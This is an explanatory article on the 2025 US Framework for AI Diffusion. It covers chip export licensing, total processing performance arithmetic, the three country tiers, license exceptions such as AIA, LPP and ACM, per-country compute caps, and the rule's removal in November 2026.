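# The 2025 US Framework for AI Diffusion and Its Rescission

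## AI chips and US export controls before January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule) was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country. It exempted most shipments to 18 US partners, capped what most other countries could buy, and allowed larger purchases by data center owners who accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new rule removed most of it.

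BIS had controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took its definitions, country lists and units of measurement from those earlier controls.

### Chips, clusters and training

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Such chips are usually compared with the H100, which the US company Nvidia released in 2022. AI developers need advanced chips to train and run models, but training requires the most chips in one place.

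The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the weights are the valuable part of an AI model. A model is a long series of mathematical operations, and its weights are numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Before training, a model's outputs are close to meaningless. Training feeds it large quantities of data, measures how good its outputs are, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little until the outputs improve. A competitor can often find a model's basic design in public documents or work it out, but producing a new set of weights means paying for the training again.

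A single H100 chip would need roughly 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule's separate control on model weights began. A cluster of 25,000 H100s working together would need a little under four months. Both estimates assume that the developer gets 40% of each chip's maximum speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. BIS noted that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade and planned far larger clusters by 2030. If frontier training needs clusters of tens of thousands of chips, a government that decides where large shipments of chips may go has some control over where frontier training can happen.

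### How a US export license works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and investigate violations, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

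An exporter begins by finding the item's category on the control list. The category for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and its paragraph .a covers the most powerful ones. Category 4A090.a covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips. Some products belong to other categories for other reasons, such as encrypting data, and paragraphs ending in .z apply the same controls to them if they reach the same performance. In later sections, "advanced AI chips" means chips in 3A090.a.

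The exporter then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The EAR sort countries into lettered Country Groups, and a country can belong to several:

- **D:1** contains countries that raise national security concerns.
- **D:4** contains countries of concern for missile technology, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among them.
- **D:5** contains countries under a US arms embargo. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Diffusion Rule, lists 24, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau does not appear in D:5, which is why the chip rules name it separately.
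- **A:5** and **A:6** contain closer partners of the United States, and the chip controls have exempted some countries because they belong to one of these groups.

Besides shipments out of the United States, the EAR can require a license for a reexport, in which a chip moves from one foreign country to another, and for an in-country transfer, in which it passes to a new user or use within the same foreign country. A distributor in Malaysia that sells H100s to a buyer in Vietnam is making a reexport, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

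Where the EAR require a license, an exporter may still be able to use a license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying if the exporter meets stated conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a signed certification from the buyer. If no exception is available, the exporter must apply to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of approval, granting the license unless it finds a reason to refuse, and others under a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to agree. In a case-by-case review, BIS applies neither presumption.

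BIS can change these starting positions without changing the license requirement itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The seller must meet strict conditions, including third-party testing in the United States. The same H200 reexported to China from another country still faces a presumption of denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A license requirement can therefore be close to a ban or little more than paperwork, depending on its exceptions and review policy, and the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement had both effects, each for different countries.

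Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, so BIS can require a license for a chip that has never been in the United States.

### Total processing performance

Chips differ so much in power that a limit on the number of chips would mean little. BIS instead counts total processing performance (TPP), for which Mayer Brown quotes the official formula:

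$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length of the operation}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can in theory complete each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step combines a multiplication and an addition, which manufacturers count as two operations. TPP is therefore the operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. Data sheets often advertise a figure twice as high that holds only for "sparse" calculations, where the chip can skip many zeros, but TPP uses the lower, "dense" figure.

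For the H100, the dense figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800 \text{ TPP}$$

At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a chip does not score higher merely because its maker quotes its speed on shorter, easier numbers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP, a yearly limit in one of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, equaled roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, consistent with the H100's score.

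Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times the H100's. Exporters calculate a shipment's TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million TPP, and a thousand B200s total 36 million. A fixed TPP limit therefore allows fewer chips as each new generation gets faster, but the same total computing power by this measure.

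TPP does not account for memory or for how quickly chips exchange data with one another, which matters in a large cluster. The H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but is better for many AI tasks because it has more and faster memory. A count of "H100-equivalents", which divides total TPP by 15,800, therefore measures only raw arithmetic capacity.

Category 3A090.a uses TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has

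- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The density test is for smaller chips, which someone could otherwise buy in large numbers to get the same computing power. For example, a data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 that measures 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If it measures 400, its density is 5.0 and it falls under 3A090.b, which covers less powerful chips. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement did not extend to 3A090.b.

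### The controls of 2022 to 2024

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a license requirement for sending the chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also covered items meant for supercomputers there and certain equipment for making advanced chips. BIS said it was concerned that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. It judged that even small numbers of chips could help with these uses, so the controls applied to any quantity.

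A year later, BIS widened the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original technical test for chips with simpler tests in paragraphs .a and .b. BIS also extended the license requirement from China to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but exempted some that also belonged to A:5 or A:6.

The other extension, effective November 17, 2023, required a license to send the chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Before then, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country without controls and buy chips there. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), it became unclear after the Diffusion Rule's announced rescission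 whether the headquarters-based requirement still applied, and BIS addressed the question in guidance of May 31, 2026.

Under the wider controls, data centers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates needed a license for each purchase, even when the US government was content to see them built. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), issued that October, offered them an alternative. A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has examined and approved in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a separate license each time. BIS had run such a program before, and now opened it to data centers outside the D:5 countries that accepted security requirements. Giving easier access in return for security commitments became a central part of the Diffusion Rule three months later.

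In December 2024, BIS expanded the controls again to cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on. It also brought more foreign-made goods under the EAR, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

All of these measures dealt with chips going to particular countries or to companies based in them. With the Diffusion Rule, BIS turned to large quantities of chips going anywhere. It wanted to keep the clusters that could train the most advanced models, and the weights of those models, in low-risk places or under strict security, out of reach of China and other countries of concern. It also wanted most trade in chips and AI services to continue, and it considered a license requirement covering every country the most effective way to achieve both aims.

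### From publication to removal

The Diffusion Rule took effect before the change of president, but exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, so exporters never had to comply. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found it still there in the middle of 2026. By then, Senator Elizabeth Warren had sent GAO a request challenging how BIS dropped the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. BIS had also drafted a replacement, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. BIS removed the text through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), hereafter the "November 2026 rule". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues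 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out which parts of the Diffusion Rule the new rule kept.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The Diffusion Rule takes effect; the Federal Register publishes it on January 15. |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it. |
| May 15, 2025 | The date for compliance with most of the rule passes without enforcement. |
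| November 19, 2025 | Senator Warren asks GAO whether the May press release was itself a "rule" in the legal sense. |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS publishes the move to case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau. |
| February 26, 2026 | The White House budget office announces that it has received a draft replacement for review. |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS states that the 2023 license requirement still covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. |
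| November 19, 2026 | The November 2026 rule takes effect. It removes most of the Diffusion Rule, restores the earlier license requirements for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, adds five more countries, and restricts remote access to chips. |

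## The three groups of countries

The numbered tiers come from commentators, not from the Diffusion Rule. BIS used two lists. The new one, paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the EAR, names the United States and 18 partners. The other was the existing Country Group D:5, to which BIS added Macau. Countries on neither list formed the largest group, and the rule does not name them individually. The law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), uses the numbering that became common.

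| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States; Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license needed if the buyer is also headquartered in Tier 1 and signs a certificate |
| Tier 2 | All other countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | License needed above a small yearly quantity; presumption of approval until the country reaches its cap |
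| Tier 3 | D:5 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; Macau | License needed; presumption of denial |

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country had to have an ecosystem that would "enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

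The framework split the European Union between Tier 1 and Tier 2. Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a briefing from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, counted 17 of the 27 members outside Tier 1. These were the 13 countries that have joined since 2004, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

Tier 2 also grouped countries that BIS had previously treated very differently. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, while those in Poland and Portugal had not. The rule therefore changed the terms of an existing control for the Gulf states and introduced a new control for the 17 EU members in the tier.

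BIS said it was leaving its strict rules for Tier 3 unchanged, and the presumption of denial for data center chips stayed in place. License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) lets exporters send certain chips to Tier 3 after notifying BIS at least 25 days ahead, but it excludes chips in 3A090.a that are designed or marketed for data centers. Exporters using the exception now also had to report a chip's memory bandwidth and whether the buyer would put it in a computing cluster.

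The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explained that Cyprus was still printed in the D:5 list but was "effectively removed", because the State Department had suspended its arms embargo on Cyprus and its list takes priority. That suspension ran only to September 30, 2024, so whether Cyprus belonged in Tier 2 or Tier 3 depended on whether the State Department renewed the suspension.

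### License Exception AIA

Tier 1 buyers could avoid the worldwide license requirement through License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). A buyer qualified if it was located in Tier 1 and neither it nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside Tier 1. For this purpose, the buyer was the company that owned the chips, even if another company ran the data center. The exception had no cap on quantity.

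Before the first shipment, the owner had to sign a one-time certificate. It promised that, without permission from BIS, it would not

- send or transfer the chips to any user, or for any use, that Part 744 of the EAR prohibits, such as certain military users;
- rent out the chips for training AI models covered by the rule's control on model weights, if the customer or its ultimate parent was based outside Tier 1;
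- send or transfer the chips themselves to a company located or headquartered outside Tier 1, or whose ultimate parent was.

The promise about renting covered only the training of very large models. A French cloud company could sign it and still rent its chips to an Indian customer who wanted to run a model or train a small one. BIS worded the promise more broadly in the preamble, which referred to access "sufficient to train" such a model. Under that wording, a large enough rental might have broken the promise regardless of how the customer used it. The certificate in the regulation itself refers only to access for training.

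The seller had to tell the buyer the control list category of the chips and send a written notice with each shipment. It also had to send the buyer's certificate to BIS if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP:

$$253{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

With Nvidia's newer B200, a buyer would reach this level at about 7,000 chips. A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six months. BIS would therefore have learned which Tier 1 buyers had enough chips for frontier training, but it would not have had to approve their purchases.

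The reporting requirement was poorly drafted. The exception's opening paragraph required sellers to submit the certificate to BIS before exporting, without mentioning a minimum quantity. The 253 million TPP threshold appeared only in a later paragraph, which did not specify a period for counting purchases, whereas BIS's exception for small orders counts by calendar year. Because the certificate was due before the first shipment, a seller would have had to know in advance whether a customer buying gradually, perhaps from several suppliers, would reach the threshold.

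BIS narrowed License Exception AIA one day after publishing the Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie, a rule of January 16, 2025 allowed chips in 3A090.a to qualify for the exception only if an "approved" or "authorized" company had designed them. Chip factories depend on their customers to classify designs correctly, and BIS wanted to limit the exception to designers likely to do so.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule, claimed that "no restrictions" applied to chip sales to the 18 partners. This was roughly true for companies headquartered in Tier 1, although they had to sign a certificate. It was wrong for companies that operated in Tier 1 but were headquartered elsewhere.

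### The headquarters test in four cases

In 2023, BIS applied a headquarters test only to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, but the Diffusion Rule applied such a test to companies from every country. This is why the United States appears on its own list of partners. Shipments into the United States are not exports, so data centers there never needed the exception. But an American company's subsidiary in Germany did, and it could qualify only if the United States counted as a Tier 1 headquarters.

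The results for four buyers of large quantities of chips, none of them a validated end user, would have been as follows.

| Buyer | Location | Headquarters | AIA available? | Review of a license application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Yes | No application needed |
| Polish-owned data center in Germany | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | No | Probably a presumption of approval; the text also supports a cap |
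| US company in Poland | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No | Presumption of approval, at least until Poland reaches its cap |
| Chinese-owned company in France | Tier 1 | Tier 3 | No | Presumption of denial |

Suppose the German company buys 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP. It signs the certificate and receives the chips. If it then buys 10,000 more, its total is 316 million TPP and BIS should have its certificate, but it still needs no license.

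The other three buyers need licenses. BIS wrote a review policy for each tier, which applies to shipments going either to a place in that tier or to a company headquartered there. Tier 1 has a presumption of approval, and Tier 3 has a presumption of denial. Tier 2 has a presumption of approval up to the country's cap and a policy of denial after that. A buyer located in one tier and headquartered in another falls under two policies at once, and BIS did not include a general rule for choosing between them.

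For the **Polish-owned data center in Germany**, the German location leads to a presumption of approval with no cap, but the Polish headquarters leads to the capped policy. The better reading is probably that no cap applies, because BIS headed the capped policy "all other destinations", which suggests that it covers only what the Tier 1 and Tier 3 policies don't. The capped policy would also be hard to apply, because BIS planned to count chips by the country they were licensed to, which is Germany, and had not meant Germany to have a cap. Even without a cap, the Polish company would have to apply for a license and wait, while a German competitor could buy chips without one.

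The **US company in Poland** has the reverse problem. It gets a presumption of approval based on its headquarters but falls under the capped policy based on its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips approved under a license count against the host country's cap unless the buyer is a validated end user. An American cloud company could therefore use up capacity that Polish buyers wanted. Whether the American company could still get approval once Poland's cap was full is less clear. The heading "all other destinations" again favors continued approval, but the policy of denial covers shipments to Poland and makes no exception for American buyers. Perkins Coie's summary contains the same overlap, since it gives companies headquartered in Tier 1 a presumption of approval and then describes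 the capped policy as covering exports to Tier 2 countries.

The company could avoid the question by becoming a validated end user, because BIS counted validated end users' chips separately. BIS has since been more lenient toward American companies abroad. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for five additional countries, including Singapore, but Morrison Foerster notes that it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US as long as the seller reports the transactions.

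Read literally, the rule gives the Chinese-owned company in France both a presumption of approval, because the chips are going to France, and a presumption of denial, because the owner is Chinese. The presumption of denial almost certainly applies. In the preamble, BIS applied it to "any entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, and BIS said it made the requirement worldwide partly to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

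The Diffusion Rule only moved the 2023 requirement for such companies to another section of the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the new worldwide requirement in May 2025, the Chinese-owned company still had to consider license requirements, but the German, Polish and American buyers no longer did.

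All four cases assume that it is clear where a company is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS added only one definition to the EAR's glossary, and it was for "model weights" rather than either of these terms. A data center in Spain owned equally by a Spanish company and an Emirati fund would have been much harder to classify.

### Do the criteria explain the list?

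BIS gave its two criteria and the list of countries but didn't show how it had applied the criteria to produce the list. The White House fact sheet restated the criteria as "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with US interests. Neither document contains an assessment of any particular country or a reason for leaving one out. Poland's digital ministry complained that the decision had no "substantive rationale" (translated in Small Wars Journal, 2025), and Wójtowicz and Zaręba called the basis for the classification unclear.

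BIS also described the second criterion differently in two parts of the rule. It explained the exception for chips by referring to firms using AI for shared security interests, but explained the exception for model weights, which covers the same countries, by referring to firms using AI in ways that "may have significant economic benefits". Switzerland, Israel and Singapore would have a strong case under the economic version.

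Dividing the EU because of diversion risk is hard to justify from what BIS published. All 27 members apply the same EU regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each country enforces it nationally, and Germany may well do so better than some other members, but BIS offered no comparison. BIS also grouped countries differently in its rule of January 16, which allowed chip designers in Taiwan and in Country Groups A:1 and A:5 to count as "authorized" if they met reporting and ownership conditions. A:5 includes Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India. The two lists don't strictly contradict each other, because trusting a chip designer that files reports is different from trusting a country with unlimited chips. Still, BIS evidently did not see a location in Poland as a serious warning sign in itself.

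The diversion criterion fits Singapore better. In November 2026, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is in Europe. This later evidence comes from a different administration, so it can't show why BIS left Singapore out of Tier 1 in 2025, but it makes that decision look reasonable.

Security interests do not explain the European placements either. The Center for European Policy Analysis's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* points to Estonia's leading role in NATO cybersecurity projects and Poland's investment in AI for defense. It argues that the United States should state any real security concerns publicly and tell these countries what they must do to reach Tier 1. Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance, was in Tier 1, but Poland and the Baltic states, which CSIS's *The AI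 Diffusion Framework* describes as frontline NATO allies, were not. Neither was Portugal, a founding member of NATO. Concern for appearances is also an unlikely explanation, since BIS offended so many allies, although an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) attributed the decision to "optics, not facts".

A more plausible explanation is that the administration wanted a short list. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote in January that US officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the most capable AI systems. If so, adding any country would have weakened the policy a little, even one with sound export controls, so a country could meet both criteria and still be left off the list. This would explain the placements of Portugal and Switzerland better than either published criterion does, but it is an inference.

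In May 2025, another article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more favorably. The rule set out no procedure for a country to move up from Tier 2. If a country's government gave the United States security assurances, its cap could be raised and its name added to paragraph (b) of the supplement, which was empty when BIS published the rule. But BIS would have had to amend the regulation to add the country to the 18 partners in paragraph (a).

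## Caps on computing power for most countries

Each Tier 2 country had a cap, which BIS called its country allocation, of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027:

$$790{,}000{,}000 \div 15{,}800 = 50{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

Every country in the group had the same cap, so India could receive no more chips under license than Malta. Once BIS had licensed enough chips to a country to reach the cap, it would have switched from a presumption of approval to a policy of denial. On paper, a policy of denial is stricter than the presumption of denial for Tier 3, which an applicant could try to overcome.

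BIS wanted the caps to limit the risk of diversion and to push large buyers toward becoming validated end users, who had separate and larger allowances. BIS argued that buyers under the cap could still develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

That claim was doubtful for early 2025 but became more plausible over time. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster of 50,000 H100s could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in just under two months. BIS estimated that a cluster of 633 million TPP in early 2025 would be about a year behind what the most advanced models needed, and the cap of 790 million was slightly above that level. But BIS expected a cluster a year behind to have about 5.1 billion TPP in 2027, and it left the cap unchanged. A country's entire allocation would then have been about 16% of such a cluster.

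### How BIS planned to count

Every license application had to include a purchase order, or an equivalent firm contract, for the actual quantity of chips. The order could be conditional on BIS granting the license. Applicants had to file separately for each capped country and state the total TPP. Licenses generally lasted one year. These requirements would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's cap for chips it might never buy, though BIS did not give this as its reason.

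BIS planned to add up the purchase orders and publish each country's running total on its website. It did not reserve part of any country's cap for particular kinds of buyers or rank them by need. A hospital that applied after a large cloud company had used up the cap would have had its application reviewed under the policy of denial.

The cap of 790 million TPP per country covered the whole period through 2027, because the regulation had BIS count "cumulatively beginning in 2025". In the preamble, BIS was inconsistent about this. One passage called the cap a "cumulative maximum installed base" for the whole period, but in another BIS planned to total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". A yearly count would have let a country receive 790 million TPP three times, or 150,000 H100-equivalents in all. The regulation's wording prevails because a preamble can help to interpret a regulation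 but can't override clear text.

The name "installed base" was also misleading. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, so a country that already had 20,000 H100s could receive as many new chips as a country that had none. BIS would have counted the chips it licensed, whether or not anyone installed them.

The count could also go down, because BIS stated in the preamble that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". If 500 of a company's H100s broke down, the country would get back 7.9 million TPP. The paragraph of the regulation that sets the cap does not mention these deductions, and BIS did not explain how it would learn that a chip had failed or left the country. Read literally, "loss" would include theft, so a chip stolen and smuggled to China would have made room for another one. BIS could still have refused the next license because of the diversion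 risk.

### How a government could double its cap

BIS could have raised a country's cap by up to 100% if the country's government gave the United States assurances that it would protect advanced chips. The highest possible cap was therefore 1.58 billion TPP, which Perkins Coie puts at roughly 100,000 high-end chips.

The State and Commerce Departments were to lead the negotiations, but a company could prompt them. An applicant that wanted more chips than the cap allowed was supposed to say so in its license application and name foreign government officials whom BIS could contact.

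BIS was less clear about what a government had to promise, asking for "appropriate national security assurances" without listing them. According to the White House fact sheet, the arrangements would align a country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. Clean energy has little to do with chip theft, and BIS did not include it in its own description.

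The list of countries whose assurances the United States had accepted was still empty on July 28, 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations. The empty list is weak evidence about whether governments would have taken the offer, because they had only four months to negotiate before BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and a higher cap didn't help a country if BIS wasn't enforcing the cap.

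### Small orders

License Exception LPP (Low Processing Performance) allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced AI chips, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. Despite its name, the exception limited the total computing power a buyer received and not the performance of each chip, so a small buyer could order the most powerful models. Buyers anywhere outside Tier 3 could use it, unless they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered in a Tier 3 country.

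Small orders did not use up any of a country's cap, according to IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from an Indian defense think tank. This fits BIS's plan to count licensed chips only. The paperwork was as follows:

1. Before the first shipment, the buyer signed a certificate. It promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, and stated that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year.
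2. The seller notified BIS in advance of any large shipment. The threshold was 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
3. The seller sent BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping.
4. The buyer notified BIS when it reached the yearly limit.

The limit covered purchases from all sellers together. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a buyer could otherwise divide its purchases into as many shipments as it liked. However, the certificate was a weak check on the limit. In the preamble, BIS wanted the buyer to certify that the new order would not take it over 26.9 million TPP, but the certificate in the regulation covers only what the buyer has already received. A buyer that had received 25 million TPP could truthfully sign it and order another 25 million, even though the second order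 would break the rule.

Subsidiaries could not claim separate allowances, because the regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips. But any number of unrelated buyers in a country could use the exception. Thirty of them, each ordering the maximum, would have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's cap for all three years.

BIS considered this safe because each buyer would have far too few chips for frontier training. A single buyer with 1,700 H100s would indeed need almost five years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. But thirty apparently unrelated buyers might be working together, or might all be selling their chips to the same person, and a seller or BIS could have caught them only by discovering the connection.

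The exception also excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. A university could therefore use it to import chips directly from a foreign seller, but not to buy the same chips from a local dealer. This made the chain of sales easier for BIS to follow, but it made the exception less useful to small buyers, who are the most likely to use a dealer.

BIS also exempted from the caps chips that exceed the performance limits of 3A090.a but aren't designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in the most powerful gaming computers. It did this by extending an existing license exception, ACA (Advanced Computing Authorized), to the whole world except Tier 3.

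### Chips in factories and warehouses

Many advanced chips pass through Tier 2 countries without staying there. A company in Malaysia might package chips or assemble them into servers and then ship them to a data center in Germany. BIS did not count these chips toward the caps. If it had, a country with a large electronics industry could have used up its cap without gaining any computing power.

License Exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) allowed companies outside Tier 3 to receive chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that these shipments did not count toward the caps. According to BIS, the exception built on a temporary license from October 2023 meant to prevent supply chain disruptions.

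The exception had four main limits:

- The company could not be headquartered in Tier 3 or have an ultimate parent there.
- No government other than that of the United States could own all of the company or otherwise control it.
- The company could not use the chips to train AI models or for anything else unrelated to development, production or storage.
- The finished products had to go to customers outside Tier 3, unless BIS had authorized otherwise.

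Companies also had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update them at least every six months. Without such records, companies could easily have held chips in a warehouse indefinitely, outside the cap. BIS set no maximum storage time, although the regulation describes storage as happening before a chip goes to its final user.

Suppose the Malaysian company receives 20,000 H100s, sends 15,000 of them to Germany in finished servers, and sells the other 5,000 to a data center in Malaysia. None of the chips count toward Malaysia's cap while they are in the factory. The 5,000 need a license when they go to the data center, and their 79 million TPP then counts toward the cap, unless the data center's owner is a validated end user.

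ACM lasted longest of the provisions in this section. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept it in the November 2026 rule while removing several other license exceptions.

### One country, three buyers

A hypothetical Tier 2 country has given no security assurances and has received no chips under license since the start of 2025. A university there wants 1,000 chips, a mid-sized cloud company wants 10,000, and a developer plans a site with 100,000. All three are based in the country, and none is a validated end user.

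If they all want H100s, the university needs 15.8 million TPP. It can import the chips under License Exception LPP, so its order doesn't count toward the cap. The cloud company needs 158 million TPP, far above the LPP limit. It applies for a license with its purchase order and benefits from the presumption of approval. It could import 1,700 of the chips under LPP to reduce the amount that counts, but this example assumes it licenses them all. The country then has 632 million TPP left under its cap, enough for 40,000 H100s.

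The developer's 100,000 H100s come to 1.58 billion TPP, twice the original cap. Because the cloud company has already used room for 10,000, the developer can apply for only 40,000 and will be 60,000 short. If the government persuades the United States to double the cap, the developer can still get only 90,000. If the developer had applied first, it could have taken the whole cap and left the cloud company with only small orders.

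If the same three buyers chose Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the country's cap would allow about 22,000 chips instead of 50,000.

| | With H100s | With B200s |
|---|---|---|
| University: 1,000 chips | 15.8 million TPP; no license needed and nothing counted | 36 million TPP; too large for LPP as a single order |
| Cloud company: 10,000 chips | 158 million TPP; license needed | 360 million TPP; license needed |
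| Left under the cap | 632 million TPP, or 40,000 chips | 394 million TPP, or about 10,900 chips |
| Developer: 100,000 chips | 1.58 billion TPP; 60,000 chips short | 3.6 billion TPP; about 89,100 chips short |
| Developer's shortfall if the cap doubles | 10,000 chips | About 67,100 chips |

The figures in the B200 column apply if the university licenses its entire order. The university could avoid needing a license by importing 740 chips in December and 260 in January, since the limit for small orders resets each calendar year.

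The 22,000 B200s that fit under the cap perform as many operations as 50,000 H100s, but the country's buyers compete with companies elsewhere that can buy 100,000 B200s. As chips improved and AI developers built larger clusters with them, a fixed cap on computing power would have limited a country to a smaller and smaller share of the world's total.

### Data center plans in India and Malaysia

Companies often announce the size of a data center in megawatts. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. On this estimate, the cap of 50,000 H100s corresponds to a data center of about 70 megawatts. With B200s, which use around 1,000 watts each, a country would reach its cap at about 44 megawatts.

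India's public AI program would have fit under the country's cap. In January 2025, the Indian government announced a shared pool of about 18,700 processors for researchers and start-ups, including about 14,400 H100s and H200s. The H100s and H200s together have about 228 million TPP, or 29% of India's cap. Less than that would have counted toward the cap, since some of the chips were in India before 2025.

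The largest commercial plans would have exceeded the cap. In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, with roughly a gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, or 14 times the cap. Google could not have avoided the cap by using the AI chips it designs itself, because its recent ones also exceed the limits of 3A090.a.

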